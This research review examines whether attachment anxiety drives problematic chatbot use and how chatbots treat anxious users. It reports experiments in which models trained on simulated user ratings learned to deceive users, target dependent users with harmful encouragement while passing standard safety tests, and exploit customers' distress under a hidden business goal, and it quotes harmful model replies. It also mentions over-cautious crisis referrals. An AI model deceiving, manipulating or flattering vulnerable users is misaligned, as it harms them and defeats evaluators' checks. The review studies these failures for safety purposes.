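Anxious people may turn to chatbots, chatbots may make people anxious, or both. A longitudinal study could separate these explanations by measuring both anxiety and use at least twice. If anxiety in January predicts problematic use in July among people whose use was the same in January, that supports the first explanation. If use in January predicts anxiety in July among people who started out equally anxious, that supports the second.

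No published study seems to have followed people over time to test whether attachment anxiety leads to problematic chatbot use or the reverse. The closest evidence concerns loneliness. In *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, a research summary from the app maker Veisund, Moen (2026) describes a study that followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. People who used social chatbots more became lonelier, and lonelier people turned to chatbots more. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) reports that a meta-analysis of 21 papers also found effects in both directions.

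Attachment anxiety might not follow the same pattern, because it tends to change more slowly than loneliness, which can shift within weeks of a move. Anxiety therefore more plausibly leads to chatbot use than results from a few months of it, though both are possible.

Even a longitudinal study can mislead if something else, such as a breakup, increases both anxiety and chatbot use. Researchers can rule this out by randomly assigning people to different kinds of chatbot use, as two trials, each a month long, have done to study dependence. Yan assessed 22 studies of chatbot use and its correlates or effects, none of which offered strong evidence of cause and effect.

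### The dispute over "attachment" and "addiction"

The clinical psychologist Onour Impram, the psychologist Attila Szabo and their colleagues reviewed 12 studies of people's involvement with robots and chatbots. They concluded that the studies show neither true attachment nor a distinct behavioral addiction, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*. The review does not cover everything published, and the team had to reconstruct its set of studies after losing the records of the original search.

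In classic attachment theory, a bond has four functions. A person wants to stay close to the attachment figure, turns to them for comfort when distressed (a safe haven), draws on them for the confidence to explore the world (a secure base), and feels distressed when separated from them.

The woman who talks to her chatbot at midnight is clearly using it as a safe haven. If she reaches for her phone whenever her boyfriend goes quiet, she may also want to keep the chatbot close. It serves as a secure base if the conversation calms her enough to sleep and to talk to her boyfriend the next day, but not if she only comes back with the same question. Nobody would know whether she feels separation distress unless the service went down or the company changed the model.

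There is some evidence of separation distress among users of companion apps. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study that interviewed 25 Replika users over time. Updates and glitches changed the character they knew, and some users grieved and gave up the relationship. In a large online community of Replika users, people who lost their companions described "losing a lifeline". Such grief fits the fourth function, separation distress, but it does not establish the other three, because people also grieve for homes and jobs.

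Researchers also disagree about how strictly to define attachment to an AI. According to *Human-AI attachment* (2026), some would recognize a robust attachment when a person seeks out an AI while upset, consistently finds comfort in it and suffers when separated from it. This definition omits the secure base, the function that a chatbot feeding endless reassurance-seeking would be least likely to provide. *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, presents research arguing, contrary to Impram and Szabo, that attachment theory does explain the bonds people form with companion apps.

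The word "addiction" causes similar problems. Impram and Szabo's team distinguishes relying on a chatbot for reassurance from losing control over the habit, neglecting other priorities for it or continuing despite real harm. Many studies are less careful. Dagnino and colleagues found papers that treat "dependence" and "addiction" as synonyms, others that distinguish them, and one that said it studied "reliance" but was about emotional bonds. Questionnaires can also confuse needing a chatbot emotionally with needing it for work. For example, a student who has tried and failed to use a chatbot less might be lonely or might need it for coursework.

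Heng and Zhang's questionnaire includes questions about loss of control, which puts it closer to the stricter meaning. But it has no validated cutoff for a disorder, and nobody interviewed the participants to check whether their lives had suffered. A high score shows that someone reports trouble controlling their use, but it isn't enough for a diagnosis.

The objection matters less for exploitation than it might seem, because a chatbot could exploit a user's insecurity about other people without her becoming attached or addicted to it. For example, a fortune-teller might charge an anxious client $30 for a weekly reading in which he tells her that her boyfriend loves her. He profits from her fear of losing her boyfriend, and the relief she pays for fades, even if she feels no attachment to the fortune-teller and meets no criterion for addiction. A chatbot could do the same to a user who thinks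 of it as a search engine, since she was insecure about people before she started using it.

The objection does matter for how a company could exploit someone. A companion character that sounds hurt when a user leaves has more power over someone distressed by separation from it, so that tactic may depend on something like an attachment bond. The objection also matters for the size of the harm, because a user who spends an hour a week on pointless reassurance is harmed less than one who has stopped seeing friends. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (2026), an editorial, makes a related distinction. It accepts that a bond with an AI can support a person's life, and its concern is repeated difficulty adapting when that bond changes.

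### Who is at risk

Surveys are a reasonable way to find out who is at risk. So far, they suggest that people who are anxious about relationships and inclined to see chatbots as humanlike are the most likely to report problematic use. Attachment anxiety alone only weakly predicts whether a particular person will report it. If the scores in the Chinese survey followed bell curves, someone one standard deviation above average in attachment anxiety would have about an 18% chance of being in the top tenth for problematic use, compared with 10% for people overall. The top tenth would begin at about 3.4 on the five-point scale, so some people in that group would report only moderate problems.

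Heng and Zhang collected no replies from the chatbots, so their data cannot show how the chatbots behaved. The correlation of .48 between attachment anxiety and problematic use could arise if a chatbot reassures everyone too much, or if it does so only with users who sound afraid of being left. It could also arise if a chatbot handles anxious people well, but the ones who seek it out already struggle to control their habits.

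The surveys also leave open how chatbots should treat users with high attachment anxiety. Waseda University suggests that chatbots for loneliness or therapy could give these users more empathetic responses. Heng and Zhang recommend nearly the opposite, that developers screen for anxious users and offer them a less humanlike product. Both proposals would have companies identify anxious users and treat them differently, but neither team tested whether its proposal would benefit those users.

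## Training on user approval: an experiment in which a model learned to target dependent users

Both of those proposals assume that a company decides to treat anxious users differently. A chatbot could also start doing so without that decision if its developers train it on users' ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced this effect in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, and much of the later argument about targeting builds on their experiment.

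### The training loop

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. They then repeated four steps:

1. The model talks with simulated users, each with a different background and opening message. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another language model, wrote about 130,000 of these openings.
2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
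3. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The rest are not used.
4. Training makes the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely, and the updated model goes back to step 1.

Real users mostly rate one answer at a time instead of comparing two, so the researchers used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which can learn from single ratings.

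The experiment used four settings. In one, simulated users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed. In the other three, users asked whether to try something risky such as gambling, discussed politics, or talked to a therapy chatbot about a habit they were struggling with. At first, all the users gave ratings that rewarded bad behavior, and within a few rounds the model behaved harmfully in every setting. For example, it told users that failed bookings had gone through, because users gave it low ratings when it admitted the error and couldn't tell when it was lying.

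### When only 2% of users are dependent

Most people in therapy would probably not reward a therapist for encouraging their drinking, so the researchers divided the therapy users into two groups. Users they called "gameable", meaning that a chatbot could win their approval by harmful means, gave high ratings to replies that supported their bad habits. The other users rated such replies poorly.

Before each reply, the model saw notes about the user, similar to a chatbot's stored memory. The researchers told Claude to give gameable users traits implying that they were "gullible/overdependent on the chatbot therapist" and easily convinced, and to give the others traits implying independence. One gameable user was a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets who was thinking of selling medication from work to buy more. Her notes described her as extremely trusting of the chatbot's advice. After training,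 the model told her, "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings."

When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while answering the other 98% appropriately. The gameable users fared about as badly as when they made up a larger share. *On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs*, a summary by the same team, suggests that the number of gameable users matters more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even if little of its training text mentions the city, and it may likewise need only enough examples of dependent users to learn how they differ. In a different kind of experiment, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that a few hundred ratings from malicious users could change what a model told everyone.

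### Tests and safeguards that fell short

Standard tests did not reveal the problem. Williams and colleagues ran a test of toxic language and two tests of sycophancy, one checking whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests one, and the other whether it praises a poem more when the user claims to like it. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model on all three. This makes sense, because nothing in the test questions suggested a dependent user. In the discussion under their summary, the researchers guessed that adding signs of dependence to the questions would bring out more of the behavior.

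The researchers then tried to prevent the harm by mixing examples from two public safety datasets into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behavior in the therapy setting fell only a little. But the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests improved, so a developer relying on them might have concluded that the safety training had worked.

Filtering helped more, but not reliably. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. None of the four versions of the filter that the researchers tried worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model became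 harmful anyway. Among borderline replies, the slightly worse ones had earned higher ratings, and the researchers suspect that the model extrapolated from this pattern.

### Other models, other training

The researchers repeated the training with three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, and harmful behavior rose in these too. The harmful behavior is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of Llama, but the 2% result comes only from Llama.

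In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) ran a broader test. They trained 11 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in versions of three of the original settings. Half of the simulated users were gameable. The researchers measured targeting by comparing how harmfully each model treated gameable users and other users.

In the therapy setting, larger models targeted gameable users much less (ρ = −0.84, where −1 would mean that targeting always fell as model size rose). In the other two settings, larger models targeted them more. In one of these, the advice setting, the only cue was how strongly a message seemed to seek validation. A user there who wanted to start smoking to stay thin for a modeling career got the reply "I think you'd be a fool not to try". The result in the advice setting is worrying because its cue is closer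 to what a real chatbot receives than a note describing the user as gullible. The models were small and old by current standards, though, and the trend may not continue.

The training method also seems to matter. Williams and colleagues picked the best and worst conversations from a large pool, so one unusually harmful reply could enter the training data if a user strongly approved of it. Eshuijs and colleagues had the model write five replies to the same message and reinforced the better ones. A model trained this way can learn only from replies it already produces fairly often, which gives its earlier safety training more influence. Most safety tests did not predict which models would become harmful, though sycophancy scores did in the advice setting.

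Newer models can also use a person's distress against them without being trained to, if a business gives them a hidden goal. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) secretly instructed 15 models to steer customers toward the option that the model would not normally recommend. Some customers wrote that they felt very anxious and couldn't think straight, while others said they were calm. Twelve of the models used customers' distress or money troubles to push the hidden goal. Among the nine open models, the instruction made models use customers' stated feelings as leverage more often, and this increase was 6.7 percentage points larger for anxious customers than for calm ones. Whether customers said they had nobody to talk to made no difference. GPT-6.1-sol, a recent OpenAI model, hardly ever pushed the goal. Because the models were following a business's instruction,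 the experiment shows that they can target distress, but not that users' ratings teach them to.

### When reassurance pays

Whether ratings teach a model to target anxious users depends on how much approval is at stake. Suppose a woman asks whether her boyfriend still loves her, and a chatbot can either give her baseless reassurance or answer honestly. Let $q$ be the probability, judging by her messages, that she is anxious. If she is, reassurance earns $g$ more approval than honesty does. If she isn't, it earns $c$ less. On average, reassurance pays when

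$$qg > (1-q)c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad q > \frac{c}{g+c}$$

$q$ must be above 0.5 if $g$ and $c$ are equal, but only above 0.1 if $g$ is nine times $c$. Training can push the model that way without the model calculating any of this.

In the ChatGPT logs of young adults, someone who used many emotion words had an estimated 29% chance of being highly anxious, compared with 20% for users overall. The table shows who would get baseless reassurance if emotion words were the only cue and the chatbot gave reassurance whenever that raised expected user approval.

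| Approval at stake | $q$ must be above | Anxious users reassured | Other users reassured |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g = c$ | 0.50 | 1% | 0.2% |
| $g = 3c$ | 0.25 | 41% | 22% |
| $g = 9c$ | 0.10 | 96% | 87% |

When the stakes are equal, the cue is too weak to matter, and almost everyone gets an honest answer. When $g$ is nine times $c$, nearly everyone gets reassurance, so an auditor would see sycophancy but little targeting. Weak cues produce substantial targeting only when the ratio of $g$ to $c$ is between these two values.

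Strong cues change this. The notes in the therapy experiment made it almost explicit which users were gameable, so $q$ was near 0 or 1 and targeting raised expected reward for almost any $g$ and $c$. The 2% result depends heavily on cues this strong. If 2% of users are gameable and a cue makes the odds five times higher, $q$ is still only about 9%, and harmful replies raise expected reward only if $g$ is nearly ten times $c$.

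In another experiment, Williams and colleagues made it harder for the model to identify gameable users by giving all users identical openings, so the model could tell them apart only by what they wrote next. After training, 75% of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users. Half of the users were gameable, and the researchers expected the percentages to change with that share, for the reason shown by the formula.

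Training usually shifts how often a model does something instead of switching it on or off. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out by how much. In the simplest case, where all reassuring replies earn one score and all honest replies another, training changes the odds of reassurance as follows:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{\beta\Delta}$$

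Here $\Delta$ is the average score of a reassuring reply minus that of an honest one, and $\beta$ is how hard training pushes toward high scores. Suppose a model gives baseless reassurance 10% of the time before training, and $\beta\Delta$ is 1 for people who write anxiously and −1 for everyone else. After training, it gives baseless reassurance to 23% of the anxious writers and 4% of the others. If the initial rate were zero, it would stay at zero for both groups.

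### Simulated users and real ones

Williams and colleagues used language models instead of humans to play the users in the training conversations, rate the replies and judge how harmful they were. The researchers acknowledge that the simulated ratings do not represent most people, but argue that this hardly matters if a small minority rates chatbots this way. They also say that repeatedly deploying such a model to real people would be expensive and possibly unethical.

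The researchers behind the targeting experiment also cited a study by Wen and colleagues in which human raters seemed to reward a model for misleading them. That support weakened when Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (the last of whom co-led the targeting experiment) found serious bugs in the study's code, described in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. In the reading task, the model had to answer questions about stories, but the program had cut the stories so short that more than 85% no longer contained the answer. When the critics fixed this and other problems in one experiment, training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72% instead of making it more misleading. They did not repeat the part with human raters. They still think that training on users' feedback encourages models to mislead people, and that this has happened in real products.

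Simulated users can also behave unlike real ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared the two and found that simulated users were more sycophantic and more eager for a relationship with the chatbot. In conversations with real people, sycophancy from either side tended to increase sycophancy from the other. But when a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model became less so in its next reply. A simulation could therefore exaggerate how needy users are and miss how sycophancy escalates in real conversations.

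Real people do prefer validating answers, but less strongly than the simulation assumed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed three large collections of human preferences. In Chatbot Arena, where the public compares models, people preferred the more validating answer in 28% of comparisons and the less validating one in 20%. The answers were equally validating in the rest. The difference was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a collection with raters from five countries. Much of the preference for validation appeared where agreeing was appropriate, for instance because the user was right.

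The exceptions are relevant to users asking about relationships. When users made false claims about morality or their dealings with other people, validating answers had a 23-point advantage in Chatbot Arena but a slight disadvantage in Community Alignment, so $g$ can depend on who rates the answers. Validating answers also had a bigger advantage when users seemed unreceptive to disagreement. None of the raters filled in an attachment questionnaire, so these data cannot show whether anxiously attached people reward reassurance more. Existing research on real users' ratings of Claude also lacks attachment scores.

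Another objection is that the cues were too strong. Williams and colleagues reply that the model can use almost any cue. In one version, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target the gameable users even faster than when it saw notes about gullibility. When they removed the notes and made the opening messages hard to tell apart, the model struggled if it could reply only once, but not if the conversation had a second turn. These results are good evidence that the model didn't need the word "gullible". They don't fully answer the objection, because half of the users in these tests were gameable, and the formula suggests that weak cues have much less effect when only 2% are. Favorite color was also a perfect cue in the simulation, and nothing people type reveals attachment anxiety so reliably.

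The experiment also did not measure attachment. The gameable users trusted the chatbot too much, while anxiously attached people often doubt the reassurance they get. A person who doubts an answer might not give it a thumbs-up, which would make $g$ small or even negative, but people may rate an answer before the doubt sets in. The simulated users also wanted approval for gambling, theft or drug use, not reassurance that somebody loved them. The color test partly addresses this objection too, because it suggests that training could pick up on attachment anxiety if anxious people's ratings differed enough, though it is unknown whether they do.

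### What companies have disclosed

Targeting individuals is harder when a company trains a model only on paid workers' ratings. Williams and colleagues point out that the model usually has no information about the worker who will rate its answer, so it can learn only what pleases raters in general. An ordinary user's rating comes with that user's messages and sometimes stored memories, so the model can learn what pleases particular kinds of people.

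Meta has tested such training on its customers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment using the heart emojis that people left on replies from Meta AI, the company's chatbot. About one reply in a thousand got a heart. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts from the reply and up to ten turns of conversation, then trained the chatbot on those predictions along with separate scores for helpfulness and safety.

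In a live test, the chatbot version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them than the ordinary version. The biggest increases came in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%, and its safety score also fell. A version that gave hearts less weight received 9.7% more of them than the ordinary version, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%.

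People tended to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the chatbot gained approval by learning to say goodbye rather than by clinging to users. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8% of replies, up from 0.7%, sometimes repeatedly while the user was still typing. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Rewarding longer conversations might have produced the opposite behavior. However, new users who gave hearts to a larger share of replies on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. The researchers broke the results down by topic but not by kind of user, so the test cannot show whether anxious people got different answers.

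OpenAI has also trained ChatGPT on users' ratings, and it withdrew an update to GPT-4o partly for that reason, beginning on April 28, 2025, three days after finishing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as another reward signal, alongside changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's user forum, the company said the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

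Ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI tests new versions on a small group of users and looks at their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and their patterns of use. The users liked this one, and OpenAI released it although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. Usage data can therefore affect which model people get even if it is never used as a training reward. Shapira and colleagues show mathematically that picking the highest-scoring of several answers amplifies sycophancy under much the same conditions as training does. Picking the most popular of several models could have a similar effect.

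Williams and colleagues name two companion apps, Chai and Replika, as platforms publicly known to optimize for some form of user feedback. Chai's developers published a method for training chatbots to keep people engaged. For most products, the public doesn't know how much weight developers give to ratings and engagement. The disclosures from Meta and OpenAI date from 2025.

The withdrawn update is good evidence that training on user approval can make a widely used chatbot more sycophantic, although OpenAI changed several things at once. The company said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Its release process did not include a sycophancy test at the time. The episode is not evidence of targeting, since OpenAI did not report whether the update treated anxious users differently from others.

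## Tests of how models answer users who seem anxious or whom they remember

Researchers don't need a company's help to compare its chatbot's replies to the same question with and without signs of attachment anxiety, but nobody seems to have published such a test. The closest tests change several things about the user at once, change the user's mood but not their attachment, or give the model a memory of users whose attachment nobody measured.

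### Simulated patients

The closest to a controlled test is a clinical audit by Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play users with one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment. The insecurely attached users resembled people high in attachment anxiety: they feared abandonment, were sensitive to rejection, tested boundaries and sought reassurance. Each simulated user also wanted one of six things, such as agreement with a belief, relief from distress, help with a risky plan or a close bond with the chatbot. The researchers ran every combination three times on nine chatbots, which made 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges each. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored how concerning the chatbot's behavior was, from 1 to 10.

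Scores were highest for psychosis and mania, lowest for OCD, and in between for depression and insecure attachment. With insecurely attached users, problems built up gradually and tended to involve dependence, avoidance and reassurance. Chatbots behaved worse with users who wanted to depend on them than with users who mainly wanted reassurance, for whom scores were lowest. That result is mildly encouraging for the woman with the silent boyfriend, but it is an average over all five vulnerabilities, and ten exchanges may be too few to show what happens when someone asks the same thing night after night.

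The researchers also simulated psychologically healthy adults who wanted the same six things. Chatbots scored significantly better with them than with the vulnerable users as a whole, and Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the risk is specific to vulnerable users. The scores don't show whether the chatbots treated the two groups differently, because the judge also saw the users' messages and was instructed to count reassurance as concerning only if it reinforced the user's problem. A chatbot could tell both kinds of user "You deserve someone who answers right away" and get a worse score for saying it to the one who fears abandonment. Scoring replies this way is sensible for measuring danger, but testing for different treatment requires comparing the replies themselves.

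The scores also don't measure how often an ordinary anxious person would get a bad answer, because the simulated users had instructions to steer the chatbot toward a failure, and a conversation could end as soon as they got one. Twenty-seven doctors did find the users' messages realistic, rating a sample 4.15 out of 5 on average. The doctors also rated how concerning the chatbot's replies were, and their ratings correlated slightly better with the AI judge's (.49) than with one another's (.41).

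Another part of the audit changed one message at a time. In about 500 conversations, the researchers found the first reply that scored 7 or more and rewrote the user message just before it to put less pressure on the chatbot, keeping the person and situation the same. The chatbot then answered both versions, and its replies to the gentler one were much less concerning. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewrote the chatbot's bad reply instead, which lowered the scores of its next five replies by about 0.4 points on average. One bad reply therefore seems to make later ones slightly worse. Researchers could also use the first method to test for targeting by swapping an anxious message for a secure one.

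The chatbots' scores differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, averaging 1.02, almost the lowest possible score. GPT-5 was next at 3.02, and Grok 4 did worst. Claude models had played the users and judged the replies, so the researchers tested Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9, still the lowest. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers tested them without the stored memory and hidden instructions that consumer products add.

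### Models that filled in the ECR

Zhou, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?*, gave the 36-item ECR to 32 language models. Each model rated every statement ten times, under instructions never to mention being an AI or lacking emotions. With the scale's midpoint, 4, as the cutoff, 26 models scored as secure and six as preoccupied, meaning high in anxiety and low in avoidance. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest anxiety score, 4.7, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the lowest, 2.2. Labels near the cutoff were unstable. GPT-5.2 averaged 4.0 and so counted as secure, although it scored as preoccupied in seven of its ten rounds.

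These scores describe what a model writes about its own imaginary relationships, not how it treats users. A model could score as secure on the questionnaire and still tell every worried user what they want to hear. Zhou and colleagues warn against reading the scores as evidence that models have emotions or stable traits.

The researchers also built a benchmark called ECBench, in which models talk to one another as friends or as a couple. One brings up a problem and the other responds. They used ten model versions, four unmodified and six with a prompt describing an attachment style. Each speaker first reworded the opening line in its own way. In one scenario, a partner wants to quit a job and study for the civil service exam despite a mortgage and a car loan. The unmodified DeepSeek-V4-Pro asked for an honest promise that the partner would pass on the first try. The preoccupied version wrote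 that the financial pressure was "crushing me" and begged the partner to "really promise".

ECBench comes close to isolating the effect of a speaker's anxiety, because the same model presents the same problem to the same listener with and without an anxious voice. But the published scores average over all speakers, so they don't show whether Gemini, for example, answered the anxious version differently. Someone with the transcripts could find out by splitting the scores by speaker.

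When the researchers prompted DeepSeek to be preoccupied, the models it was comforting gave it an average rating of 4.24 out of 5 for making them feel "understood", compared with 3.93 for the unmodified version. Two AI judges gave it 4.75 for emotional support, compared with 3.75 for the unmodified version. In a sample of conversations from six models, the AI judges ranked the preoccupied DeepSeek first, but the average score from four human annotators put it third. Preference training that relies on AI ratings might therefore reward neediness more than people would.

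Two graduate students also tested eight of the versions. Both scored above the cutoff for attachment anxiety, and one was also high in avoidance. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-3.5 Turbo the highest ratings, 4.0 out of 5, and gave 1.4 to a DeepSeek version prompted to be dismissive. The ratings are weak evidence about anxious people in particular, because there were only two testers, neither was secure, and hardly anyone would enjoy a cold companion.

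### Sad users and warm models

Mood is easier to vary than attachment style, because a single added sentence can change it. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested five models this way, including GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They rewrote the chatbot's side of real conversations in a warmer style and trained each model on the result. They then asked the original and warm versions the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, sometimes adding a sentence in which the user expressed an emotion, closeness to the model or something else personal.

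On plain questions, the warm models made 7.4 percentage points more errors than the originals. When the user sounded sad, the gap was 11.9 points. The part of the gap that depends on the combination of warmth training and sadness is the difference between the two:

$$(\text{warm} - \text{original})_{\text{sad}} - (\text{warm} - \text{original})_{\text{plain}} = 11.9 - 7.4 = 4.5$$

For every 100 questions from users who expressed sadness, a warm model made about four or five more errors than its performance on plain questions would predict. Anger, happiness and closeness to the model had no significant effect of this kind, although closeness sounds more like attachment than sadness does. The warm models were also more sycophantic. When users expressed an emotion and stated a wrong belief, the warm models' error rate was 12.1 percentage points higher than the originals', compared with 6.8 points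 higher when users did neither.

Training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These models' error rates stayed about the same or fell. Prompting models to be warm, without training them, caused smaller and less consistent increases in errors.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth is to blame for these declines. They argue that warm-trained models should be compared with models trained on the same kind of conversations with the original wording unchanged. In three models with about 8 billion parameters, that neutral training often harmed performance as much as warm training, or more. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on questions about common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% with either kind of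 training.

The two findings may both be right. Small models seem to lose abilities more easily when developers retrain them, and the only model in the earlier study whose general knowledge clearly suffered was the smallest. The three models that got cold training were much larger, and the conversations alone did them little harm. But a cold style is also more direct and concise, which may suit quiz questions, so the cold models are not a perfectly neutral comparison.

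Shi and colleagues ran their own test of how a user's mood affects a model's answers, called EmoFact. They made eight variants of each of 1,664 questions by adding a sad, angry, happy or desperate remark before or after it. They tested Llama and DeepSeek models, each in an unmodified version and two retrained ones. Emotional remarks made all six versions slightly less sycophantic, but even the least sycophantic still sided with the user in about 87% of cases. The remarks also made the models more honest on a test of whether they contradict their own beliefs under pressure. In Llama, desperate remarks raised honesty the most.

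The unmodified Llama's accuracy on medical questions fell from 43% to 29% when the questions were emotional, partly because it sometimes referred users to crisis services instead of answering. So a model can respond to distress by becoming overcautious, which is nearly the opposite of telling people what they want to hear.

The later study mostly did not find the extra loss of accuracy in warm models. On the trivia questions, which both teams used, emotional remarks lowered accuracy by 4 points in the unmodified Llama and 5 in the warm one, and by 4 points in the unmodified DeepSeek and only 1 in the warm one. They average over four emotions, and the warm models had different training data from those in the earlier study, so the figures don't refute the earlier result for sadness. But they are a reason not to assume that it holds for every warm model. Neither study tested models as capable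 as today's best, and their questions had known answers, unlike the question of whether a boyfriend still cares.

### What happens when a model remembers the user

A chatbot may have notes about a user even if her message gives no sign of her feelings. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 college students use a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks, during which they sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose dilemmas where the forum had decided the person was in the wrong, and rewrote them so that any student could have asked the question. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it contained no hint that the user had done something wrong.

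Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, and with a memory profile (a model's summary of the student based on that history). The table shows how often replies were sycophantic without context and how many percentage points each kind of context added.

| Model | No context | Full history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
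| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

A profile contains less information than the conversations it is based on, yet it had a much larger effect in three of the models. This is probably because the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which a model may treat as a request to be agreeable. The content of the history also seems to matter less than one might expect. Sycophancy still rose by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama when the researchers gave the models random conversations unrelated to the student.

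Jain and colleagues also checked whether some students got more sycophantic answers than others. Gender and political views made no significant difference. The accuracy of the model's guesses about a student's personality also made no significant difference in the two models for which they had the data. Memory thus seems to have made some models more agreeable toward all students alike, but with only 38 students, the study could have missed moderate differences between them. The researchers did not measure attachment, and they left out romantic conflicts, where attachment anxiety would matter most.

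The models did adapt to individuals when they explained political issues. The more accurately a model had inferred a student's politics, the more closely the student rated its explanations as matching their own views. For each extra point of accuracy on a five-point scale, the match was 0.20 points closer on a four-point scale for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 points closer for GPT-4.1 Mini. A model that correctly inferred that someone fears abandonment might adapt its relationship advice in a similar way, but nobody seems to have tested that.

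Memory in commercial products may also work differently from the version the researchers had to build. GPT-5.1's result is encouraging because it was the newest of the five models, but the result comes from a single model with one kind of memory.

### Three reasons for a different reply

If tests showed that a chatbot answers anxious users differently from secure ones, the difference could have several causes. The chatbot might be showing appropriate empathy by acknowledging a user's fear without changing its view of the facts. It might be imitating the user's alarmed tone. Or it might have learned in training that people who write anxiously approve of reassurance. Only the last would be evidence that ratings had taught it to target anxious users, as ratings taught a model to target certain users in the simulated therapy experiment by Williams and colleagues.

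To recognize appropriate empathy, a test has to score a chatbot's handling of facts and feelings separately. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that does this with 500 scenarios, in each of which a simulated user presses a chatbot over five messages. An AI judge gives one score for sycophancy and another for how well the chatbot acknowledged what the user had shared. Under the benchmark's rules, a chatbot should change its position when the user offers new evidence, but not merely because the user is upset or insists. Ignoring or exaggerating the user's feelings counts as a separate fault.

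By these rules, the reply "One message proves nothing" is accurate but ignores the woman's distress. "That wait sounds painful, but one short message doesn't tell you how he feels" does well on both accuracy and sympathy. Pulipaka and colleagues argue that some earlier benchmarks would have penalized the sympathy, and that training chatbots to do well on such benchmarks could make them cold. They tested eight widely used models and found that under pressure the models either gave in or, when told to put accuracy first, became dismissive. Their benchmark includes scenarios about intimate relationships, but it doesn't present the same scenario with an anxious user and a calm one.

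When a user asks hopefully whether her boyfriend loves her, either imitation or learned reassurance could lead a chatbot to say yes, so the two are hard to tell apart. If she instead writes in a panic that he is about to leave, a chatbot that imitates her would treat the breakup as likely, while one that has learned to reassure would deny it. Researchers could also test a calm message, with her fear of abandonment recorded only in the stored memory, which leaves no anxious tone to imitate. The table lists the response expected under each explanation.

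| Explanation | Panicked message saying he will leave | Calm question, with the fear noted in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate empathy | Acknowledges the fear and says the evidence is weak | Says the evidence is weak, perhaps more gently |
| Imitation | Agrees that he may be leaving | Gives the same plain answer as to anyone |
| Learned reassurance | Insists that he loves her | Insists that he loves her |

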